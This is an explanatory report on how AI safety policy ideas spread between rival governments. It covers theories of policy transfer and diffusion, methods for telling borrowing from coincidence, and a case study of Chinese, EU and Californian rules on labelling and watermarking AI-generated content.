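# How AI safety policy ideas travel between rival governments

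## What does it mean for a policy to travel between governments?

AI safety policy consists of the rules and public institutions governments use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that compete over AI, above all the United States and China, often adopt similar rules, and it is seldom obvious whether one copied another. Political scientists developed most of their terms and theories for this problem while studying older subjects such as taxes, pensions and human rights treaties.

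China's rules on AI-generated content show how hard it can be to trace where a policy came from. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and three other agencies ordered companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video from 1 September that year. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* gathers the official commentary that accompanied the order. In one article, Jin Bo, deputy director of a research institute under the Ministry of Public Security, described such labelling as an international norm, citing the EU's AI Act, an Australian government consultation response, two American proposals and a British bill. In its own question-and-answer document, the CAC cited no foreign law and traced the labels to three earlier Chinese regulations. In a September commentary, *给人工智能生成合成内容贴上数字标识*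 ("Putting digital labels on AI-generated content"), Zou Xiaoxiang (2025) cited the EU Act, Californian bills and South Korea's AI law, but also said that the Chinese rules built on a 2022 regulation.

These citations do not show whether China borrowed anything. An official may cite a foreign law because it gave the ministry the idea, or because the citation makes a home-grown rule look normal.

### Transfer, diffusion and convergence

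*Learning from abroad* (Dolowitz and Marsh, 2000) defines policy transfer as a process in which people use knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions and ideas from one political setting to develop their own in another. Under this definition, a ministry must have used its knowledge of a foreign statute in what it then did; having a translation on file is not enough.

Policy transfer is still defined very broadly. In *What Have We Learned from Policy Transfer Research?*, Benson and Jordan (2011) list what researchers have counted as transferable, from goals and instruments to ideologies and "negative lessons", where a government studies a foreign policy and decides to avoid it. They worry that almost any movement of knowledge could qualify. Richard Rose had written in 1991 about "lesson drawing", which he treated as voluntary and rational. Dolowitz and Marsh introduced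 the broader term "policy transfer" in 1996 to include cases where one government pushes or forces a policy on another. Calling something a transfer is therefore not very informative unless the writer also specifies what moved and under how much pressure.

Diffusion is a claim about probabilities. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, say that it occurs when policy decisions in one country are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Their null hypothesis is that governments decide independently. Suppose *x* stands for everything else that bears on country B's decision, including its politics, its economy and any shock that hits many countries at once. Diffusion from A to B then means that

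P(B adopts | A has adopted, *x*) ≠ P(B adopts | A has not adopted, *x*).

Most of the difficulty is in *x*. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 alarmed many governments within the same few months. If they all chose similar rules, they may have been responding more to the chatbot than to each other.

Convergence is growing similarity between policies over time, whatever the cause. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, stresses that it differs from diffusion, which is a process that may or may not result in convergence. A common shock can produce convergence without diffusion. Diffusion can also occur with little convergence. Benson and Jordan report that the EU pressed environmental goals on its member states, partly by coercion, but national policies converged only a little. Gilardi also notes that in 1889 the statistician Francis Galton, commenting on a paper that compared the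 marriage laws of different peoples, asked whether the customs were independent or "duplicate copies of the same original". Social scientists still call this Galton's problem.

The distinction between transfer and diffusion is less sharp, and Gilardi considers the underlying phenomenon essentially the same. In practice, researchers who study transfer usually follow one policy through documents and interviews, while those who study diffusion compare many countries statistically. Four governments with a few years of AI rules between them provide little data for statistical comparison, so the evidence on AI has to come mostly from tracing particular cases. "Borrowing" is a convenient general word for taking a policy idea from another government, whatever the motive and however much is taken.

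### Four mechanisms

Simmons and colleagues sort the ways in which one government's choice can affect another's into coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

In coercion, a strong government, or an international organisation it influences, changes what a weaker government stands to gain or lose. It can do this by force, by economic rewards and penalties, or by controlling information and expertise. In the late 1980s the EU made free movement of capital across borders a condition of membership, and countries that wanted to join complied. It is debatable whether "coercion" is the right word for this, since nobody made them apply. Gilardi would in principle exclude such conditions from diffusion because they come from above, and diffusion properly concerns governments that influence each other as equals. In a softer form of coercion, a large country acting alone changes the situation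 so much that others have little choice but to follow, whether or not it meant to influence them.

Competition can spread a policy without a more powerful government imposing it. Governments that want the same investment or export customers watch each other, and when one adopts a policy that investors like, the others fear losing business if they don't follow. The standard example is the bilateral investment treaty, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign one when their closest competitors for trade and investment had already done so. The theory rests on the demanding assumptions that the policy affects where money or production goes, that it does so fairly soon, and that governments know who their competitors are. If the theory is right, a country will follow its economic equals more readily than the greatest power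 of the day. The theory doesn't predict whether the policies that spread will be strict or lax, or whether they will be good, because investors only have to believe in them.

Learning occurs when another government's experience changes officials' beliefs about what works. Paraguay's military rulers could see from neighbouring countries that giving up power need not end in a bloodbath or drive the ruling party from office, and this made elections less frightening. In the strict, Bayesian version of the theory, officials revise their beliefs as a careful statistician would. They take their earlier odds that a policy works and multiply them by how many times more probable the new evidence is if the policy works than if it does not. A ministry that starts at even odds, and then sees a foreign result that is three times as probable if the policy works, should move to odds of three to one, or 75%.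 Simmons and colleagues stress that officials who update this way can still reach a false conclusion. They also doubt that officials can gather all the relevant evidence. Many will attend to a few conspicuous successes, or to whatever their existing contacts tell them.

Emulation means adopting a policy because others' adoption has made it look proper or prestigious, without evidence that it works. For example, many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights, but higher welfare spending followed only in developed countries, because the poorer signatories lacked the money. Simmons and colleagues read this as a sign of how strong an international norm can be even where a government cannot carry it out, rather than as evidence of bad faith. Governments tend to emulate countries they regard as peers, often ones that share their language, religion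 or history.

Simmons and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. When the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attaches conditions to a loan, a government may comply because it needs the money or because it has come to agree with the Fund's economic views. Learning from a few admired countries is also hard to tell from emulating them. Jin Bo's appeal to an "international norm" is the language of emulation, but it appeared in a commentary written to explain a finished rule to the public, so it is weak evidence of why the drafters chose labels.

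### Which mechanisms did researchers find at work?

The same three scholars later drew the results together in a book of studies on economic and political liberalisation. The studies covered democracy, women's rights, corporate taxes, cuts in public employment, privatisation, investment treaties and the opening of capital markets. Each allowed for domestic conditions and for shocks common to many countries before comparing the mechanisms. In *Conclusion*, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation and much less for coercion or fully rational learning.

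Competition mattered most where investors could see a direct link between a policy and their returns. After the United States lowered corporate tax rates and closed loopholes in 1986, other rich countries made similar changes. Duane Swank found that they did so despite evidence that the American approach did not work and would not work for them. An observer who saw only the sequence of reforms might well have called it learning.

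Emulation mattered more where the effects of a policy were harder to see. Privatisation is the clearest case. Researchers have found it very hard to show that privatisation makes firms more profitable or economies more productive, although for years economists treated Margaret Thatcher's sales of British state companies as an experiment from which the rest of the world had learned. Kogut and Macpherson found that countries with more American-trained economics PhDs were more likely to privatise. They checked whether this was because governments already keen to privatise had hired such economists, and concluded that it was not. Political scientists call such experts an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share beliefs about causes and remedies and whose advice governments seek.

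The evidence for coercion was mixed. Countries on IMF programmes were more likely to privatise and to sign investment treaties, but the researchers who found these links hesitated to attribute them to pressure. A government willing to accept the Fund's terms may have wanted the reforms anyway.

The results did show some learning. Governments signed more investment treaties in years when the treaties seemed to bring in more investment, and countries were more likely to open their capital markets when neighbours that had done so were growing. In their study of public employment, Lee and Strang found that evidence that cuts had helped another country's economy made further cuts more likely, while contrary evidence had no such influence. Governments learned only from evidence that fit the prevailing economic theory. Garrett and colleagues conclude that rational learning requires more information,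 and sounder inference from it, than governments can usually manage.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. The studies covered dozens of countries over decades, and outcomes such as growth and investment that were already being measured. AI safety rules are only a few years old. Some aim to prevent catastrophes, meaning mass harm from AI-aided weapons or cyberattacks, or from a loss of human control over AI, and when such a rule works there is little to observe. Strict learning should therefore be harder than it was for tax policy, leaving more room for what Garrett and colleagues call "mimicry without a real performance check". None of the studies was designed to examine how policies travel between strategic rivals. The closest evidence comes from Quinn and Toyoda, who found that foreign influence can hold a policy back as well as spread it. In their study, anti-capitalist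 sentiment in other countries made a government less likely to open its capital markets.

### How much moves, and how it goes wrong

Governments rarely adopt a foreign policy in full, and Dolowitz and Marsh distinguish four degrees of transfer. Copying means adopting the policy directly and completely. Emulation means adopting the ideas behind it but working out the details independently. Combination mixes elements from several places. In inspiration, the weakest degree, a foreign example prompts a change, but the final policy does not draw on its design. There are other scales, such as Rose's later one, which has seven steps, beginning with "photocopying".

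The literature uses "emulation" in two senses. Dolowitz and Marsh use it to describe how much a government borrows, while Simmons and colleagues use it to describe why a government borrows. If a ministry copied a foreign statute word for word purely for prestige, that would be emulation only in the second sense. The rest of this report uses "emulation" only for the motive, and uses "adaptation" for taking an idea and redrafting the details.

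How much of a policy travels depends partly on whether it is a principle or a model. Gilardi describes this distinction, which Kurt Weyland drew, as one between an idea that leaves several designs open and an idea that prescribes one. Chile's privatised pensions of the 1980s were a model, and such models tend to spread without much alteration. Universal health coverage is a principle, and countries that embraced it built quite different systems. AI labelling comes in both forms. "Tell people when content is AI-generated" is a principle that almost any government could accept, so two governments may share it and have almost nothing else in common. The mandatory standard that accompanied China's 2025 rules is a model, which Zou describes as fixing even the size and duration of visible labels.

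Dolowitz and Marsh also give three reasons why transferred policies fail. In uninformed transfer, the borrower knows too little about how the policy works in its country of origin. A government that copied China's filing requirement for algorithms from the published text, without knowing what officials do with the filings, would run this risk. Incomplete transfer leaves out something that made the original work. China's labelling rules require platforms to check uploaded files for hidden marks and app stores to check whether AI apps can label content, so a country that adopted only the duty to label would be taking the easier part. Inappropriate transfer ignores economic, social, political or ideological differences, as when a country where companies can first go to court adopts a rule that relies on a regulator's power to shut down a service overnight. These explanations assume that the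 borrower wanted the policy to work, but a government that adopted it for appearances may be content with the result.

### Four governments and their rules

China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes three layers of rules: basic statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information; administrative measures that each address a particular technology or risk; and technical standards. Many of the standards come from a national committee known as TC260, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) usually leads, but it seldom acts alone. Seven agencies issued the interim measures on generative AI (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) explains the opinions that three agencies issued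 on AI agents (software that carries out tasks with some independence). Agencies can issue documents like these without a vote in the legislature, which helps them move quickly.

The EU covers nearly every kind of AI system with one statute, the AI Act. *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* calls this a "horizontal" approach, in contrast to China's "vertical" rules for separate technologies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024. As an EU regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most other systems.

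In the United States, power over AI is scattered. Congress has passed no general AI statute, so federal policy has relied on presidential orders, which the next president can cancel. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main AI order on the first day of his new term in January 2025. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical guidance that companies may follow or ignore. States pass their own AI laws, and California has been the most active. Voluntary commitments cover some of what the law does not. ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* contrasts China's compulsory labels with the provenance marks that OpenAI, Google and other American companies have agreed to use.

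The United Kingdom has mostly relied on regulators it already had. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sets overall policy, and the data protection, competition, broadcasting, finance and medicines regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields.

These differences affect which ideas can travel. A Chinese agency can turn a foreign idea into a binding measure within months, while in Washington the same idea may get no further than a bill or a voluntary standard. Ideas can also travel from China. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, judged that China was leading the way in AI regulation and asked what other regulators could learn from it.

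The four governments also have different relationships with one another. Britain, the EU and the United States compete for AI companies, researchers and investment, which is the kind of competition Simmons and colleagues had in mind. A British minister might ease a rule to attract an American laboratory without wanting to weaken the United States. The rivalry between the United States and China extends to military and political power, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. Neither government can easily dictate the other's domestic rules, and neither would readily call the other a peer. Transfers among the Western governments are a useful baseline. If a rule spreads across the Atlantic within a year but China never adopts it, rivalry is one possible reason and the difference in political systems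 is another.

Four policy instruments, or specific tools of government, recur in these places in one form or another:

- labelling duties, which require marks on AI-generated content, either explicit ones that people can see or hear or implicit ones that only machines read in the file or signal;
- registration, a duty to file details of an AI model or service with a public authority, which may or may not involve approval;
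- evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, used above all on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time;
- AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks, usually without power to regulate.

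## How can borrowing be told apart from coincidence?

Suppose one government orders companies to label AI-generated video, and another does the same a year later. The second government may have borrowed the rule. But both countries may have had the same problem, such as fraud using faked video, and labels are a fairly obvious response to it. A shock such as the release of ChatGPT may have pushed both to act in the same period. Or both may have worked from a third source, such as a recommendation by an international organisation. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative methods for the study of policy diffusion*, adds that pure chance can also look like diffusion.

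If a shared problem explains the similarity between two countries' rules, each country should act when the problem becomes serious there, whatever the other has done. If a shared shock explains it, even governments with little contact should act at about the same time. If both rules came from a third source, they should resemble it more closely than they resemble each other. Borrowing is possible only if officials in the later country knew of the earlier rule.

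More than one explanation can be true. For example, ChatGPT might have alarmed a ministry, which then looked for foreign rules to copy. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi 2009) argues that learning usually needs such a trigger, because a government must have some other reason to reconsider its policy before foreign experience matters. It is therefore best to ask whether the later government would have adopted much the same rule, at about the same time, if the earlier rule had never existed.

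### The statistical model

Political scientists often approach this question with event history analysis, which Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, introduced to the field. The data have one row for each government in each year, starting when the first government adopts the policy. A government stays in the data until it adopts and then drops out. A standard version of the model is

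logit h_i(t) = a + b·X_i(t) + r·Σ_j w_ij·y_j(t−1).

The terms are as follows:

- h_i(t) is the hazard, the probability that government *i* adopts the policy in year *t*, given that it has not done so already. The logit of h is the logarithm of the odds, ln[h/(1 − h)].
- a sets the baseline, meaning the log odds of adoption when everything else in the equation is zero. Researchers usually add terms that let the baseline change over time.
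- X_i(t) stands for the conditions government *i* faces in year *t*, such as its wealth, its ruling party and any shock common to all countries. The coefficients b measure how much these conditions matter.
- y_j(t−1) is 1 if another government *j* had adopted the policy by the end of the previous year, and 0 if it had not.
- w_ij is a weight for how closely *i* is connected to *j*. The symbol Σ_j means adding up the weighted adoptions of all the other governments.
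- r measures how much those earlier adoptions change the odds that *i* will adopt. If governments decide independently, r is zero.

Suppose the weights for each government add up to 1 and r is 1.1. If a government has a 10% chance of adopting when no other government has, its odds are one to nine. Once all the others have adopted, its odds roughly triple to one to three, which is a 25% chance.

Researchers choose the weights based on their theory of how policies spread. To test whether competition spread tax cuts, Swank weighted countries by their trade and investment links. In a study of local smoking bans in the United States, Shipan and Volden counted nearby cities without a ban and gave larger ones more weight. Starke points out that such measures capture a channel through which influence could flow, and that researchers then have to assume it did. *A diffusion network event history estimator*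 presents another approach, which uses past decisions to infer who influences whom.

Berry and Berry found that American states were more likely to start a lottery if neighbouring states had one, and that elections and poor state finances mattered too. By 1986, the last year they studied, 27 states had lotteries.

Four governments are too few for an analysis like this. A researcher who studied China, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom from 2022 to 2026 would have at most 20 rows of data and four adoptions. The first adopter had nobody to follow, so at most three adoptions could provide evidence about r. The researcher would have to use this data to estimate the baseline, r and a coefficient for every domestic condition that might matter. The model also needs 12 weights, because each of the four governments may give a different amount of attention to each of the other three.

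Giving every government equal weight doesn't solve the problem. In any year, all the governments that have not yet adopted the policy would face the same number of earlier adopters. The influence term would rise equally for all of them, as would the effect of a shared shock, so the model could not separate the two. Unequal weights would separate them, but the answer would then depend heavily on the weights the researcher chose.

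Even much larger samples can mislead when a policy is in the early stages of spreading, as nearly all AI rules are. Mallinson and Jansa (2025) report in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* that some studies of American states begin when only eight to 12 of the 50 have adopted a policy, and that a few more adoptions can change the results drastically. For example, an early study of medical marijuana laws found that they spread between states with similar ideologies, but the effect disappeared when Mallinson and a colleague repeated the work with more years of data. The first states to adopt a policy often have different reasons from those that follow, so an early estimate may describe only the first adopters.

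The model also usually uses the same r for every government and every year. Meseguer and Gilardi cite a study by Sarah Brooks in which neighbours influenced pension privatisation in Latin America and eastern Europe but not in rich countries. Assuming a constant r is especially doubtful for rivals. If Britain tends to follow the EU while the United States avoids anything that looks Chinese, a single estimate of r could come out near zero even though foreign examples affected both countries' decisions.

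Drolc, Gandrud and Williams (2021) also warn, in *Taking Time (and Space) Seriously*, that small mistakes in specifying the model can lead scholars to infer diffusion where there is none. Leaving foreign influence out of the model can mislead them too. When Franzese and Hays added it to an earlier study of taxes on capital, they found that the original had overestimated the effect of domestic politics.

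Another difficulty is that researchers tend to choose policies that have spread widely. In AI policy, labels, registers, evaluations and safety institutes attract attention because several governments have them. Rules that one government adopted and the others ignored are just as relevant to how often rivals borrow.

### Process tracing

The main alternative is process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. The researcher uses drafts, minutes, interviews and dates to reconstruct how officials reached one decision, and asks which explanation fits each step.

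Weyland traced how Chile's privatised pensions spread to other Latin American countries, partly by interviewing many of the people involved. As Starke recounts, the budget director of Bolivia's finance ministry, Helga Salinas, went to a business conference where the architect of the Chilean reform, José Piñera, was the main speaker. She talked to him over lunch and later described the meeting as the start of Bolivia's privatisation project. Bolivian officials then consulted Chilean experts for years. Weyland also checked the rival explanation that international lenders had pushed the reforms. He found that in most cases the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund supported the change only after it was under way.

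Evidence this strong is rare, so it helps to know how much a weaker clue is worth. Collier sorts evidence into four tests. A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does not rule it out. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but social scientists seldom find one. Collier illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one suspect carried a possible murder weapon, which kept him under suspicion but did not show that he was the killer.

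Judged by these tests, the usual clues to borrowing rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. Features with no local reason. Sharman (2010), in *Dysfunctional Policy Transfer in National Tax Blacklists*, found that overcommitted policymakers had cut and pasted foreign models and reproduced their errors. Two drafters working independently are very unlikely to make the same mistake. An AI rule that used a category from another country's legal system, with no meaning in its own, would be similar evidence.
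2. Shared wording. A long or odd passage that appears in both texts is close to a smoking gun. Stock phrases such as "safe and trustworthy AI" are worth almost nothing. Translation between Chinese and English destroys most exact matches, so a researcher may have to compare unusual definitions or the order in which a rule lists its exceptions.
3. Citations in official records. A drafting memo that discusses the foreign rule before the ministry has made up its mind is strong evidence. A citation in a commentary published afterwards, like Jin Bo's, is much weaker.
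4. Movement of people. Officials who studied abroad, or advisers who worked for both governments, had the opportunity to carry an idea. Opportunity alone is a straw in the wind. It becomes much stronger when a participant connects a particular meeting to what the ministry did next, as Salinas did.
5. Timing. The borrower must act after the foreign rule, or at least a draft of it, became known. This is a hoop test. It can eliminate a claim of borrowing, but many things happen after other things without being caused by them.

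The order can change with the quality of the evidence. A detailed interview about a meeting is better evidence than a vague citation in a memo. The top three clues can all mislead, because two governments may have copied the same error, sentence or reference from a third source. The researcher has to look for that source before concluding that one government copied the other.

Missing evidence of borrowing is hard to interpret, particularly between rivals. Starke notes that policymakers may rename a borrowed policy and hide its origin to take the credit. An American official who took an idea from China would also worry about seeming to admire a rival. The fact that no American document cites a Chinese rule is therefore weaker evidence against borrowing than a lack of citations to a British rule would be.

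Process tracing is better at showing that borrowing happened than at showing why. Lee and Strang make this objection about a study of Australian public sector reforms that drew on British ones. Australia might have looked to Britain because of its colonial past, close political ties or economic competition, and more detail about the British programme would not settle which. Starke replies that researchers can sometimes find evidence of motives if they first work out what each motive would lead officials to do. In *Policy diffusion and interpretive process tracing*, Münch (2026) studies the spread, to Germany and across Europe, of programmes that help migrants return home voluntarily, and argues that researchers need to examine what a policy meant to officials and not rely only on abstract models of diffusion.

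### What a single clue is worth

Researchers can weigh a clue by the same Bayesian updating that the strict theory of learning attributes to officials. Let *p* be the probability of borrowing before the researcher sees the clue, *q* the probability of seeing the clue if there was borrowing, and *s* the probability of seeing it if there was not. Once the researcher has seen the clue, the probability of borrowing is

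p·q / [p·q + (1 − p)·s].

Suppose, in an invented case, that borrowing and coincidence each start with a probability of 0.5. The researcher then finds that the new rule contains an unusual definition that also appears in the foreign rule. If such a match has a probability of 0.8 under borrowing and 0.2 under coincidence, the probability of borrowing rises to (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8.

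Suppose the researcher had found only that the new rule came within two years of the foreign one. This might have a probability of 0.9 under borrowing, but 0.7 otherwise, since many governments were writing AI rules at the time. The probability of borrowing would then be 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35), or about 0.56. Under borrowing, the timing is even more probable than the shared definition, but it hardly changes the conclusion because it is also probable under the rival explanations. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of *q* to *s*, which is 4 for the definition and about 1.3 for the timing.

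If the two clues are independent, the researcher can multiply these ratios, which brings the probability of borrowing to about 0.84. But such clues are often not independent. A drafter may have pasted one paragraph containing both the shared definition and the shared list of exceptions, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

The figure of 0.2 for "otherwise" also combines several explanations. Suppose the initial 0.5 for no borrowing consists of 0.4 for a shared problem or shock and 0.1 for a common third source. The unusual definition might appear in both rules with probability 0.05 if there was only a shared problem or shock, but 0.8 if both drafters used the same third text. The weighted average is still 0.2. After the researcher finds the definition, the probability of a shared problem or shock falls to 0.04, while that of a third source rises to 0.16. Independent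 invention is almost ruled out, but borrowing remains five times as likely as a third source.

Researchers disagree about whether to put numbers on such judgements. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives step-by-step guidelines, with caveats. *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the approach against recent doubts, including some about how to frame hypotheses so that only one can be true. That is difficult here because a government can face the same problem as its rival and also borrow the rival's solution. For most AI rules, nobody has good grounds for choosing a probability of 0.8 over 0.6, so the arithmetic is useful mainly for making researchers ask how likely a clue would be without borrowing.

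### Two recent studies of similarity

In 2026 two pairs of researchers measured how similar AI policies are across many countries. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) analysed 74 national AI strategies from around the world, along with strategies from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region. They recorded which goals, approaches and principles each document contained.

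Of the 74 national strategies, 71 supported national AI research and 68 supported ethical use of AI. Only 23 listed human rights as a goal, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation. Governments agreed much more on broad aims than on costly or politically difficult commitments. The near-unanimous support for research is weak evidence of borrowing, for the same reason that the timing clue is weak. Almost any government that writes an AI strategy will say that it supports research, whether or not it has read another government's strategy.

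The release of ChatGPT cannot explain most of this agreement, since 51 of the strategies date from 2022 or earlier. Faveri and Bhasin believe that convergence accelerated after 2020, but their charts show how often an element appears each year without adjusting for the number of strategies published, which varied from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They acknowledge this problem and say they had to leave out 11 strategies not written in English.

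Faveri and Bhasin found that regional and national strategies matched most closely in Africa, and suggest that countries with little capacity may have used the African Union's strategy as a template. That is plausible, but the African Union may instead have written down priorities its members already shared. Drafting records could help settle the question, but the study did not examine them. Faveri and Bhasin describe the causal mechanisms as "underexplored".

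Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and compared the registers' schemas, meaning the set of fields officials fill in for each register. These registers list AI systems that governments themselves use, unlike those in which companies must file their models. They left out China's Beian filing system because they found a public search page for it but no official dataset.

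Researchers reduced the registers' schemas to 23 comparable fields, such as the system's name, purpose and legal basis. For each pair of registers, they divided the number of fields that both contained by the number that at least one contained, so identical schemas would score 1. Across 120 pairs, the scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.85 and averaged 0.53. Chile and Colombia were the most similar pair, but the registers did not fall into clear regional groups.

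Das and Guha then tested whether registers that governments or organisations had adopted at about the same time were more alike. The 82 pairs adopted within two years of each other had an average similarity of 0.540, compared with 0.504 for the 38 pairs adopted further apart. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeatedly shuffled the adoption dates among the registers. A gap at least that large appeared in about 18% of the shuffles (p = 0.184), so the test gave no good evidence of convergence. It doesn't rule out borrowing either, because a government that copied a five-year-old register would have raised the average similarity of the pairs further apart.

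Das and Guha decline to infer any mechanism of diffusion from these scores. Registers may look alike because officials faced similar administrative problems, followed norms already widely used, or had a limited vocabulary for describing AI. Governments also adapt what they borrow, so registers with a common origin may have different schemas. Das and Guha say that researchers would need evidence of relationships among the adopters to identify a mechanism. This could include direct use of a template, technical assistance, shared professional networks or records of how policymakers designed the register.

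Every register in the data has fields for a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, so these fields reveal nothing about borrowing. Only the French and Dutch registers have a field for the system's legal basis, which might be evidence of borrowing. A researcher could ask the officials who designed those registers where the field came from. An obvious possible source for both is EU data protection law, which applies in both countries and requires a legal basis for processing personal data.

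## How did China, the EU and the US come to require labels on AI-generated content?

Labelling is a good case for these tests. China, the EU and California have all published detailed rules for AI-generated content, and China acted early enough for the others to have copied it. The rules also look alike at first sight, because all three combine a visible mark with one that only machines can read.

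### Labels, metadata and watermarks

A visible label is a notice such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of an image, or a spoken announcement at the start of a recording. People can see or hear it without special software, but anyone with an editing program can cut it out or cover it. The Oxford China Policy Lab's newsletter, ocpl, reports that free removal tools are available on GitHub and paid removal services on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies offer tools that erase the companies' own labels from images.

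Metadata is descriptive information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main Western format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A program that follows the C2PA standard writes a record of the file's origin, adds a hash (a short code calculated from the content) and signs the record with a cryptographic key. If someone changes the image, the hash no longer matches, and if someone changes the record, the signature is no longer valid. However, anyone can still delete the record. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and converting or re-uploading a file often removes it.

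A watermark, in the technical sense, is a faint pattern in the content itself. In an image, the pattern is made of tiny pixel changes that a detector can recognise. It usually survives a screenshot, but heavy compression or having another AI model redraw the picture can destroy it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded files from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded those they could. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but not those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors look for, which include an invisible watermark.

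Text has no pixels, so a text watermark has to influence the choice of words. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, describes a well-known method. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), a secret procedure sorts the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model leans slightly towards green. A detector that knows the procedure counts the green tokens in a passage. If the passage has T tokens, g of them are green, and green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, the detector calculates

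z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens. A count of 140 gives a z-score of about 5.7, which fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages would reach by chance. If an editor rewrites enough of the passage to reduce the count to 120, the z-score drops to 2.8, which roughly one in 400 unmarked passages would reach. Short passages are also difficult to detect. A 20-token reply with the original 70% share of green tokens scores only 1.8. Computer code is harder still, because the model often has only one acceptable next token and so cannot favour a green one.

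When a file has no mark, platforms use classifiers, models that guess from the content whether AI made it. ocpl cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91% on fully AI-generated images but 55% on real images that AI had partly edited.

### When each government acted

China's labelling rules began in 2019, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and two other agencies required "prominent labelling" of non-authentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2020, but the agencies did not define "prominent". Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, required platforms that found unlabelled synthetic material to label it before passing it on.

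The 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions, which took effect on 10 January 2023, extended the duty to text, images and virtual scenes. They also introduced explicit labels for content that might confuse the public and implicit labels for all synthetic content. The 2025 Measures and their mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, gave technical instructions for applying these labels. Both have applied alongside the older rules since 1 September 2025.

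In the EU, the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included a duty for users of AI systems to disclose deepfakes. Negotiations that ended in December 2023 added a duty for AI companies to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Both duties are in Article 50 of the Act. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, listed prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms can take against serious risks to society.

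Article 50 gives little technical detail, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice. Cooley's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency and Watermarking Released* (2025) dates the first draft to 17 December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), six experts drafted the final version with input from more than 180 stakeholders, and the Commission published it on 10 June 2026. The European Commission (2026) has since judged the Code adequate and counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Lenovo.

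Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the digital omnibus gave AI systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. That extension has now expired (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A large company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The US federal government relied on promises and guidance and never required labels. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, pledged to the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images. That October, Joe Biden's executive order told the Commerce Department to study ways to label and detect AI-generated content and to write guidance for federal agencies. The order did not require private companies to label content, and Donald Trump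 revoked it in January 2025.

Many American legislators wanted to go further. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, searched for bills and laws on the subject from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. They found 43, mostly American, of which only seven had become law. They doubt that companies will mark content without outside pressure, because marks may put customers off. In 2024, for example, OpenAI reportedly held back a text watermark for ChatGPT partly because it feared losing users.

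California has gone furthest. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in September 2024 and covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. In October 2025 a second law, AB 853, delayed the start of SB 942 from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It also added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. In September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues listed California with China and the EU as places where the law now required marking or disclosure.

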